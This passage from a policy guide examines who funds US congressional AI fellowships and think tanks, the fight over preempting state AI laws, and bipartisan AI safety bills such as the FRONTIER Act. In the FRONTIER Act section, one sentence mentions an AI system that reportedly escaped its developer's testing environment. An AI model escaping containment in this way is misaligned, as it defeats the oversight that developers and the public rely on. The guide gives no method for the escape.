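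*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, December 2023) described a fellowship that AI companies helped fund directly. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has funded science fellows in government for 50 years, had placed six AI specialists in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, and Horizon contributed $150,000. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, had suggested the idea to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July, and the fellows were at work by October. Heinrich and Rounds each took one of these fellows in addition to one from Horizon.

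The AAAS said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or which office they joined, and Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative. Bordelon reported nothing that contradicts either statement. The companies and Mundie did affect which subject the fellows worked on, though, because without them the Senate would probably not have received six extra AI specialists that autumn. Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee.

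TechCongress, which splits its fellows equally between the parties, told Bordelon that it no longer took corporate money. But Impala's database entry on Horizon's grants, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. Money from a large donor can pass through several nonprofits before it pays a salary, so applicants need to ask about the earlier funders as well as the last one.

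### Horizon in 2026

Horizon now places fellows in Congress, the executive branch and think tanks for up to two years. Its advertisement for the 2027 class, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship*, lists base salaries of $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior level. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks. Applications for the 2027 class closed on 30 August. Fellows train part-time from January to March and look for a host in April and May. They decide which offices to approach, Horizon provides introductions and interview preparation, and the host directs their work. Over 90% of former fellows have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government. Horizon also runs a nine-month online Career Accelerator, which gives participants a mentor and career advice.

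Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023). It also accepts no corporate or government funding, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory for grant-seekers.

Horizon's tax records don't fully identify its donors. For 2024, Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which someone gives money to a charity and later recommends where the charity should send it. The filings list the charity but not the original donor, so the $10.9 million could have come from Moskovitz, employees of AI companies, or people with no connection to either. A ban on corporate money would still allow a personal gift from an AI company's founder.

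### Criticism from the right

The main critics in Politico's October 2023 story were academics who wanted Congress to deal with bias, misinformation and other current problems. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, retold the story and described the funder as left-wing. That version has since become the more common one in Washington.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon to export controls on advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks may well have wanted a fellow because he already worried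 about China. The Examiner also counted nine Horizon placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which would be unusual for a Democratic operation. According to Cause IQ, which compiles nonprofits' tax data, Horizon's board members have included Michael Kratsios, who became Trump's science adviser in 2025.

Horizon's finances are also easy to misread. The Examiner reported that Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz and Tuna's organisations, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, yet Cause IQ lists total contributions of $3.9 million for that year. Both figures can be right, because American nonprofits generally record a multi-year grant as income when the funder commits to it, even if the money arrives later. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give the couple's share of Horizon's donations, and would put it at an impossible 300%.

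*AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026), a Daily Signal article from May 2026, examined three groups that had advised Anthropic on how its AI model, Claude, handles elections, including the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation. Lucas, who writes for a conservative readership, listed the foundation's grants from left-leaning donors: $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation in 2024, $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, and $350,000 from the Hewlett Foundation. These grants total about $3 million. He also reported that two conservative foundations, Bradley and Scaife, had each given it more than $300,000 a year.

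Zach Graves, the foundation's president, replied that no single funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. He said its work helps shape funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around". Graves had himself raised concerns about corporate sponsorship in 2023, when he told Bordelon that the Google and Facebook branding on two congressional fellowships was "very problematic".

The 10% figure is a good kind of answer because outsiders can check it. If Packard's whole $1.7 million counted toward 2024, the foundation would have needed at least $17 million in revenue that year to stay within the limit. If the grant covered several years, it would have needed less. Graves was also describing the situation in 2026, not 2024. Lucas did not report the foundation's total revenue, so readers would have to find it in the foundation's accounts to test the claim.

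Even an accurate 10% figure may reveal little about who funds the AI work. A donor that gives $1 million to a think tank with a $10 million budget supplies 10% of its funding, but that $1 million could pay for the whole AI team.

The foundation's staff are better evidence than its donor list of whether the money has pulled it leftward. It hired Dean Ball as a senior fellow after he drafted Trump's AI plan, and it trains mid-career staff through a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* describes. If Packard and Coefficient were trying to buy progressive positions, they had little success. Coefficient may support the foundation because some conservatives there already take AI risk seriously. In that case, the grants would strengthen one conservative view of AI against others without changing anyone's mind.

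Disclosure would have helped Humans First, the populist group that Amy Kremer chairs. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the hostile newsletter The Dossier, reported that two Center for AI Safety employees had incorporated the group without advertising the connection. The center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient. Kremer is clearly a conservative, but because the group hadn't disclosed the link, an opponent revealed it.

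By September 2026, several Trump officials were attacking effective altruism by name. Forlini reported in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) that the Department of War had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". That month, Fox News published Mizell's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (2026), and the Washington Examiner published Crozier's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026). Anyone applying to a Republican office should assume the interviewer has seen stories like these.

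### The charge of regulatory capture

On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in a post on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". He was replying to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had called AI a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025).

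In November, Sacks extended the accusation to donors. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. He also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of the risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work to manage them.

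The total may be right, but the poll does not show what the money achieved. China and the United States differ in many ways besides their AI philanthropy. Sacks would need evidence that distrust grew faster among people the funded campaigns reached than among similar people they did not reach. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

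Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, answered the accusation against his company in a statement on its website. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, so it covers Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year at the time of the statement. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, that startups are among its most important customers, and that it would prefer a single federal standard to differing state laws.

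The exemption is a strong answer to the complaint about startups. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year, that would be 25% of revenue for a startup earning $20 million, 1% for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.1% for Anthropic. Small companies would suffer most without an exemption, which is why some of Politico's critics objected to licensing, but under SB 53 those companies pay nothing. Anthropic may still gain a slight advantage over large competitors that had not already been publishing their procedures.

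Motives are harder to establish, since people can believe in a danger and also profit from rules against it. In Anthropic's favour, Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners", although licensing would probably have protected established developers more than any other rule under discussion. The accusation would be much stronger if Anthropic lobbied for duties that bound its rivals and spared itself, or dropped its support for a safety rule once the rule became expensive. Sacks has not produced evidence of either. Fortune reported that he repeated the charge on his podcast in August 2026, after leaving government. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, had defended Anthropic in Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025), but he is a prominent Democratic donor and is unlikely to have persuaded many Republicans.

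The financial tie between safety groups and AI companies deserves more attention than it got in that exchange. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any profits from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy, so his grantees could benefit from them even though he would not. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next large increase in safety funding depends on AI companies going public. Semafor expects Coefficient, which it calls a favourite of Anthropic executives, to handle much of the new money. A nonprofit that hopes for a grant from this money has a stake in Anthropic's share price even if nobody at Anthropic contacts it.

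### Choosing people and directing their work

Funders can influence policy by affecting who gets a job or by telling that person what to do in it. Critics often treat evidence of one as proof of the other.

| | Funding that selects people | Funding that directs their work |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for it | Selection criteria that match the funder's concerns; posts only in subjects the funder cares about | Grant terms that require certain conclusions; funder approval of drafts; instructions to staff |
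| Evidence against it | Sceptics of the funder's views win places as often as similar applicants | Staff publish work the funder dislikes and keep its support |
| Horizon | The 2022 wording and the focus on AI and biotechnology point this way; some fellows have published criticism of apocalyptic arguments about AI | Politico and the Examiner reported none; hosts supervise the fellows |
| AAAS AI fellows | Mundie and the companies helped to determine the subject; the AAAS chose the people | Bordelon reported none |

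A fellowship can change policy through whom it selects, without telling fellows what to do. If a dozen fellows already worry about catastrophic risk, they will raise it in a dozen offices without prompting. The members they work for can ignore them, but an overstretched office may have no other AI specialist to offer a different view. Comparing the views of accepted and rejected applicants would show how strong this effect is, and Horizon could commission that comparison without naming anybody.

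Stretton proposes keeping fellows away from any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. For an AI fellowship whose funder has an interest in AI policy, that would rule out most of the work. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure of where the fellows come from. Disclosure is the better rule for general AI work, but fellows should stay out of decisions that would directly benefit a company that helps pay them.

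Congress could avoid much of the problem by hiring its own experts. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow to his personal office for the new Congress. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, found no other House member who had recruited personal staff to work only on AI. Until more members do the same, many specialists will need outside money to work in Congress.

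### What to ask, disclose and decline

An applicant should put these questions to a fellowship or think tank before accepting an offer:

1. Who pays for this particular post, and which donors have supplied more than 10% of the organisation's money in the past three years?
2. How much arrives through donor-advised funds, and does the organisation know who the original donors are?
3. Do any large donors own shares in AI companies?
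4. Does any donor help to choose staff, read drafts, or receive reports on what individuals are doing?
5. When did someone here last publish something a major donor disliked, and what happened afterwards?

Documents are better evidence than assurances. In its tax filing, reproduced by Siviq, Horizon promises to give its conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements to anyone who asks. A programme that cannot answer the fourth question clearly is a bad place to work, whatever its politics.

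Applicants should tell the host office where their funding comes from before anyone asks. A Horizon fellow might say, "Horizon pays my salary, and much of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, who has invested in Anthropic. Horizon doesn't see my work or tell me what to recommend." The second sentence has to be true, and the fellow should be ready to show the agreement. Anyone who owns shares or options in an AI company should disclose those too, since they create a more direct conflict than a grant to an employer. People who were involved in effective altruism should say so if an interviewer asks, and explain what they believe now. Old posts and attendance lists are easy to find, so denying the connection would do more damage than admitting it.

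Nobody should accept a post that lets the funder approve their conclusions, or give a funder confidential information from a congressional office. It is also sensible to turn down individual tasks that affect a funder's business. A fellow whose salary comes partly from Nvidia could reasonably advise on how agencies use AI to detect benefit fraud, but should leave chip export rules to a colleague.

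A host office can ask the same five questions. It can then name the fellow's funder in the staff biography and have a permanent aide check any work that affects the funder's investments. Heinrich's office told Politico that its Horizon fellow always worked under senior staff. Think tanks should publish who funds their AI team as well as who funds the whole institution.

An organisation with a mixed donor base could probably survive losing any one donor, which makes it easier to publish something that donor dislikes. Its donors may still agree about AI, since a progressive foundation and a conservative one might both want stricter rules for AI companies, or both oppose them. Dependence on one donor does not prove that the donor controls the research. Nearly all of CSET's money came from a funder known for its concern about AI's future harms, but CSET told Politico that it chose its own research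 projects and recommendations, and that some of its researchers had emphasised present harms. An applicant to an organisation with one main donor should read some of its papers that depart from the donor's priorities and find out whether the people who wrote them still work there.

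## Winning support from both parties for a bill

Because of the filibuster, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the Senate can vote on them. From January 2027 a Democratic Congress will also face President Trump's veto. An AI bill therefore needs support from both Republicans and Democrats to become law in the next two years, and its supporters do best to start recruiting them before anyone writes the text.

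### The order of work

Winning support from both parties starts with a problem that neither party already claims as its own, which the four partisan triggers can help identify. Household electricity bills are a recent example. Legis1 reports that the Ratepayer Protection Act, meant to shield consumers from the cost of powering data centres, cleared a House subcommittee 52–0. Republicans could defend the bill as protecting customers, and Democrats could defend it as making large companies pay their share.

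The bill then needs a lead sponsor from each party. The best candidates sit on the committee that will handle it and have colleagues who follow their lead on the subject. A member with unusual views for their party is often easier to recruit but brings fewer votes. Both sponsors should help write the bill, because a member who receives a finished draft has little reason to defend it when people complain about it.

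Witnesses and outside groups can also help win support from both parties. In September 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine testified to Congress about their 16-year-old son, who they said had died by suicide after a chatbot encouraged him. Members of either party could respond to that testimony without first agreeing about regulation. Outside groups usually have a more obvious political leaning. Point of View's *AI Threat to Children*, a reposted National Review article, quotes Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which it describes as left-leaning. A coalition with people from both sides can send each congressional office someone closer to its politics.

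Sponsors should settle the policy tool only after that, meaning who has to do what, who enforces it, and what each side gets in return. They should ask every group which single provision would turn it against the bill, because these objections are much easier to deal with in private than after the draft is public.

The last job is to hold the coalition together through a vote. A bill that clears committee still needs party leaders to give it floor time, and they often don't. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. In the meantime, supporters need to keep counting likely votes and reread every new draft, because a change that wins over one member can lose another.

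### Agreement on paper in 2024

All 24 members of the House task force on AI, half from each party, backed the 85 recommendations in its report. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that there had been "a real bipartisan push to do something". Very little legislation followed. The most prominent AI measure to pass since then, the Take It Down Act, was a separate bill that Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced in the Senate.

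Part of the reason is that the task force could not send bills to the floor, so its ideas depended on committees that had no duty to take them up. It was also easier to agree on recommendations than on a law, since members could endorse a general aim without deciding who would pay for it or which regulator would gain power. On federal preemption of state AI laws, which later divided Congress, the task force recommended a study of existing rules. Five months later, House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws.

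### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The same part of the package gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise its computer systems, partly with AI.

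Republicans chose this package because Congress was passing it through budget reconciliation, which avoids the filibuster. Axios (2025) pointed out that the procedure let them advance technology policies that one party can rarely pass alone. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the section containing the moratorium 29 to 24. The committee's record, *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows the same result for the energy section, so the members were probably voting with their parties on a package. The totals are therefore weak evidence of what any of them thought of state AI laws.

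The full House passed the package by 215 votes to 214. Woolf reports in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no. Her vote alone would have defeated the package that day. A phone call telling her office about the moratorium might have been the most valuable advocacy of the fight, but opposition grew mostly after the House had voted.

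In the Senate, provisions passed through reconciliation have to affect federal spending or revenue. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Republicans held 53 seats and could pass the package without any Democrats. However, senators can also amend a reconciliation bill by a simple majority. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the moratorium, they would need only four Republicans to join them.

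Josh Hawley, who distrusts the large technology companies, was among the first to object. Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, who were already unhappy with the cost of the package, also rebelled. The moratorium gave defenders of states' rights another reason to object. Woolf's list of rebels may not be complete, but with those three against the moratorium, Cruz needed to keep the support of Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee.

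Cruz and Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, was among those who contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed it 99 to 1 early on 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

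That total greatly overstates the opposition. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a bipartisan advocacy group, told Woolf that everyone had realised "the votes weren't there". Even Cruz, who had written the provision, voted to remove it. Once it was certain to fail, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting on the record to keep it.

### What advocates changed

Many of these politicians would have opposed the moratorium without any help from AI safety groups. Hawley was "pretty unequivocal" from the start, according to Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works with both parties. Blackburn's state had already passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitation. She, Tillis and two Democrats also sponsored the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on unauthorised copies of people's voices and likenesses.

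State politicians had their own laws to defend. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, wrote an open letter against the moratorium because it would have undone a child protection law her legislature had just passed, and the legislature would not meet again for two years. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders that they supported Trump's package but opposed the moratorium in it. Their letter was probably more useful to nervous Republican senators than anything from a think tank, because it showed that they could oppose the moratorium and still support Trump.

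Outside pressure had its clearest effect on the compromise. Blackburn agreed to a five-year moratorium but abandoned it within days, after the calls from Bannon and his allies. She may also have decided that the exemptions were too weak, but given the timing, the calls probably mattered. AI safety groups can claim some credit if they alerted those allies or supplied their arguments. Woolf's account doesn't establish how much they did either, and several of his sources work for groups that benefit from association with the victory.

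The alliance also had an easier task than supporters of a new law would have. Bernie Sanders, labour unions, Republican governors and religious conservatives only had to agree that the moratorium was a bad idea, without choosing a regulator, defining a dangerous model or deciding what companies should do about one.

### How the preemption fight has gone since

Republican leaders tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes the new language they were circulating that November. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill but left it out in December, as reported in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Trump then issued his order against state AI laws. The order could pressure states but not cancel their laws.

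In March 2026 the White House proposed a narrower division of powers. Biometric Update reported that states would keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety but could not regulate the development of AI, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". In June, two House members based a bipartisan draft on a similar distinction.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would have blocked | Result |
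|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget package | Most AI regulation, for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| June 2025 | Cruz–Blackburn compromise | Most AI regulation, for five years, with exemptions | Blackburn withdrew |
| November 2025 | Addition to the defence bill | State AI laws generally | Republicans left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Laws on the development of AI models, for three years | The sponsors revised it |
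| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models | In committee in September |

The preemption proposals became much narrower in 2026, which is a gain for people who care about children's safety or consumer protection. The gain is less obvious for people worried about catastrophic risk, because the laws still at issue in July 2026 were the ones they cared about most, and groups satisfied by the exemptions had less reason to keep fighting alongside them. Whether to accept preemption now depends mainly on whether the federal rules offered in exchange are better than the state rules they would replace.

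### Two bills with sponsors from both parties

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a programme in the Department of Energy to test the most powerful AI systems for dangers such as loss of human control. Developers would have to take part before releasing a system, and those that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law.

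On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-led the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that combined safety rules with preemption of state law. In a joint article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties". Obernolte's side would get a pause in state regulation of AI development, and Trahan's would get audits of the leading developers every six months.

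The draft drew opposition from both parties. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. Progressives in Trahan's state complained too, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) included Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, among the opponents, and some industry groups also disliked it.

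Most of the Democratic complaints were about state laws. Roll Call (2026) reported that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks for AI-generated content. Trahan's office said that frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", although the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The office defended the change to the training-data law by saying that the law applied to startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

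The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, released polls showing that 56% of Obernolte's constituents and 63% of Trahan's opposed the effort. These figures, reported by Gizmodo, warrant caution because the group described the California question as being about efforts to "weaken" laws on catastrophic risk, and few people want to weaken a safety law. A question about replacing several state standards with one national standard would probably have found less opposition.

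Five days after publishing the draft, Trahan told reporters she was open to changes and wanted action that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026). She and Obernolte then introduced the draft's safety rules separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam joined them as sponsors. The bill requires the largest developers to publish risk-management plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. The government could also order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a company that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day.

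*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) collects statements in which each sponsor explained the bill to their own side. Franklin stressed that it covered only a handful of companies and spared startups. Houchin mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week. Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law".

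The biggest change was to preemption. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says states could not impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, but would keep their powers over children's safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. This won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, according to Trahan's office. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases.

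None of this won either party's support in time. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the same six sponsors and a referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. On 19 November, after the Democrats won the House, Targeted News Service published Trahan's announcement of an updated version, with the full text to follow. This bill and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

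The two bills ran into trouble for different reasons. Hawley and Blumenthal already agreed about testing, and Blumenthal had earlier wanted to license developers. Their bill had a sponsor from each party but offered little to the many Republicans who favour light regulation. It also had to go through a committee whose chair considered testing unnecessary. Obernolte and Trahan traded concessions, so each had to ask colleagues to accept something they disliked. Trahan had the harder job at first, because the unions and progressive groups that opposed preemption had influence over nearly every House Democrat.

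The change of control in January will ease some of these problems, since Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair and Trahan will join the majority on Energy and Commerce. Trahan could try to satisfy the unions by dropping preemption, but she would probably lose Obernolte's support and would give Trump an easy reason for a veto. A more promising change would be to let states keep any safety rule at least as strict as the federal one. Industry would dislike this, since it wants the bill so that it can avoid different state rules.

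### Requiring co-sponsors from both parties

Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied for mandatory safety rules. He advises advocates to insist on co-sponsors from both parties for any bill they endorse. He blames part of the Republican hostility to AI regulation on advocates who worked through the Biden administration. An executive order needs only the president's approval, and Republicans who had no part in Biden's order on AI had strong reason to cancel it.

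Green-Lowe also suggests that advocacy groups make sure the open letters they sign don't insult either party. He recommends that they keep track of their staff's politics and hire from whichever party is missing, so that someone in the office can spot language that would annoy a Republican or a Democrat. He thinks that about four hours of training is enough to stop most people from comparing AI to climate change or COVID, comparisons that strike many conservatives as partisan.

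Other advice aims to keep any single group from dominating the issue. Gun control in the United States shows the risk. It was largely a matter of crime prevention until 1977, when activists took over the National Rifle Association's annual meeting and turned the organisation toward defending the right to bear arms. After that, supporters on both sides saw their position as part of their political identity. To avoid this with AI, advocates can publish joint statements by experts of different politics, brief conservative and liberal journalists at the same time, and hold regular briefings for members of both parties. Developers could also report accidents confidentially to a shared database, as airline staff do, so that politicians argue from the same facts.

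Some advocates recommend that AI safety groups stay friendly but neutral toward people who focus on bias and discrimination, because Republicans associate that work with the left. But civil rights groups and unions have influence with Democrats that technical experts lack, and the moratorium's opponents needed every Democratic senator. AI safety groups would do better to cooperate with these groups on particular votes, while keeping separate names, staff and public statements, than to avoid them altogether.

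Green-Lowe's account of the Biden order also leaves out part of the choice advocates faced. Congress was not about to pass a safety law in 2023. The order got major developers to tell the government about their safety tests for a time, and it made such testing seem more normal. Waiting for Republican co-sponsors would have avoided some hostility but might have produced nothing.

### Whether this produces weak bills

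Requiring every bill to have sponsors from both parties gives each party a veto over its contents, so only weak bills may survive. The House Science Committee's record offers some evidence for this concern. The committee voted 29–0 for both a bill to develop voluntary guidelines on preparing federal data for AI and a bill on AI security and innovation. Few people would oppose voluntary data guidelines, but the guidelines would also do little to reassure people worried about advanced AI.

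Even on the popular cause of electricity costs, the House passed a cautious bill. The data centre bill it passed in September 2026 would require state regulators to consider a standard under which data centres pay the full cost of new power, but would not require them to adopt it, the Associated Press reported.

One-party control has not reliably produced strong AI laws either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills on frontier AI and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while modest ones that stayed close to what companies already did had become law. Democrats dominate California's legislature and hold its governorship. The legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Industry pressure and doubts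 about the rules themselves must account for much of that outcome, since Republican opposition cannot explain it.

Bipartisan laws can also be strong when they target a narrow harm. The Take It Down Act carries criminal penalties and requires platforms to remove the images it covers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are substantial, but they remain a proposal. So far, Congress has agreed on binding rules for specific abuses that nobody wants to defend, but not for how companies develop their most capable models.

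Advocates who want a bill to become law before 2029 lose little by requiring sponsors from both parties, because Trump would almost certainly veto a strong bill that only Democrats supported. They lose more if their aim is to prepare for the next president. Democrats could pass a strict bill in the House in 2027, knowing it would not become law, to establish a position for 2029. That might give them better text when they have the votes, but Republicans would by then have voted against mandatory safety rules and would have to explain any change of mind.

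Advocates who want to keep both possibilities open could support a bipartisan bill and publish their own stronger proposal as a standard for judging it. They should decide in advance which provisions are essential, such as audits by people the developer doesn't control. Otherwise, the sponsors can make a series of concessions that each look reasonable but together leave a bill that only blocks state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, for example, called the June draft the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

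### Two groups that tried to work with both parties

The Center for AI Policy wrote model legislation that would have set up a federal office to keep technical safety standards up to date. Green-Lowe estimated that the group's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. The center spent much of its effort talking to congressional offices, partly so that a bill would be ready if a crisis made members want one.

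The center sometimes mistook friendly remarks for support. In October 2024 it published *The Need for AI Safety Has Bipartisan Consensus at the Highest Ranks*, which relied mainly on a speech by President Biden and social media posts by Ivanka Trump, who held no office. The center acknowledged in the same article that none of the bipartisan AI bills in Congress seemed close to passing. Less than four months later, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

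The center ran out of money in 2025 and closed. Its closure is better evidence about its donors than about whether its approach could have worked in Congress, since waiting for a crisis may take years of funding before it produces anything. Someone joining a similar group should ask how many months of funding it has and whether its funders will accept a year in which no bill it supports becomes law.

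ARI has lasted longer and covers more subjects. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The group's priorities include protecting children from dangerous AI products, preventing crime, safeguarding national security and reducing the long-term risks of frontier models. Its staff can therefore find something to discuss with almost any office, and can return to catastrophic risk after working with that office on something else. The risk is that members will take up only the child safety bills.

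ARI works with both parties but still opposes some bipartisan bills. When the June draft appeared, Carson said it would turn the "current floor on state AI legislation" into "a federal ceiling", according to MacKenzie, meaning that states could no longer go further than Congress had. ARI also ran advertisements against the draft in Massachusetts, as Roll Call reported, which put direct pressure on Trahan. The group softened its position in July, but in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, it still objected to preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

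In its principles for a federal law, ARI argues that government should do the first independent safety checks itself because a private auditing industry doesn't yet exist. Private auditors could take over later with government approval. Many Republicans would find government checks harder to accept than the private audits in the FRONTIER Act, so ARI's own proposals are not a midpoint between the parties. ARI was willing to work with Hawley on one bill and fight Trahan on another because of what the bills contained, so a congressional office dealing with the group needs to know its position on preemption and auditing as well as its bipartisan reputation.

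## Restating AI risk after the 2024 election

Advocates who want votes from both parties often describe the same danger differently to different offices. Political scientists call such a description a frame, because it suggests who should care about a problem and what they should do. After Republicans won the White House and both chambers of Congress in November 2024, many people in AI safety decided they needed new frames. Biden's officials had promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and often covered bias, privacy and catastrophic accidents in the same documents, so "safety" sounded to many Republicans like part of a Democratic programme. Advocates began to write about security instead, and took their case to conservative outlets and conferences.

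### Three proposals from around the election

AE Studio, a software company that also researches alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), published *Making a conservative case for alignment* in November 2024. Its staff had been pitching Republican lawmakers for months in case Trump won. The company recommended linking AI risk to the conservative wish to preserve what earlier generations built. It also argued that well-aligned AI is more useful, so alignment work would help American companies and the country's position against China. Its evidence was mostly its staff's own conversations, along with a survey in which more than 98% of the alignment researchers and effective altruists who replied did not call themselves conservative.

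The argument about usefulness reached official policy. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research into controlling and interpreting AI systems, partly because the military cannot rely on systems it doesn't understand. But AE Studio deserves little credit for this, since Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had used a similar argument in October 2024. The argument is also weak support for a law, because if safer AI is more profitable, companies have reason to build it without being forced. A Republican could accept the argument and still vote against mandatory tests.

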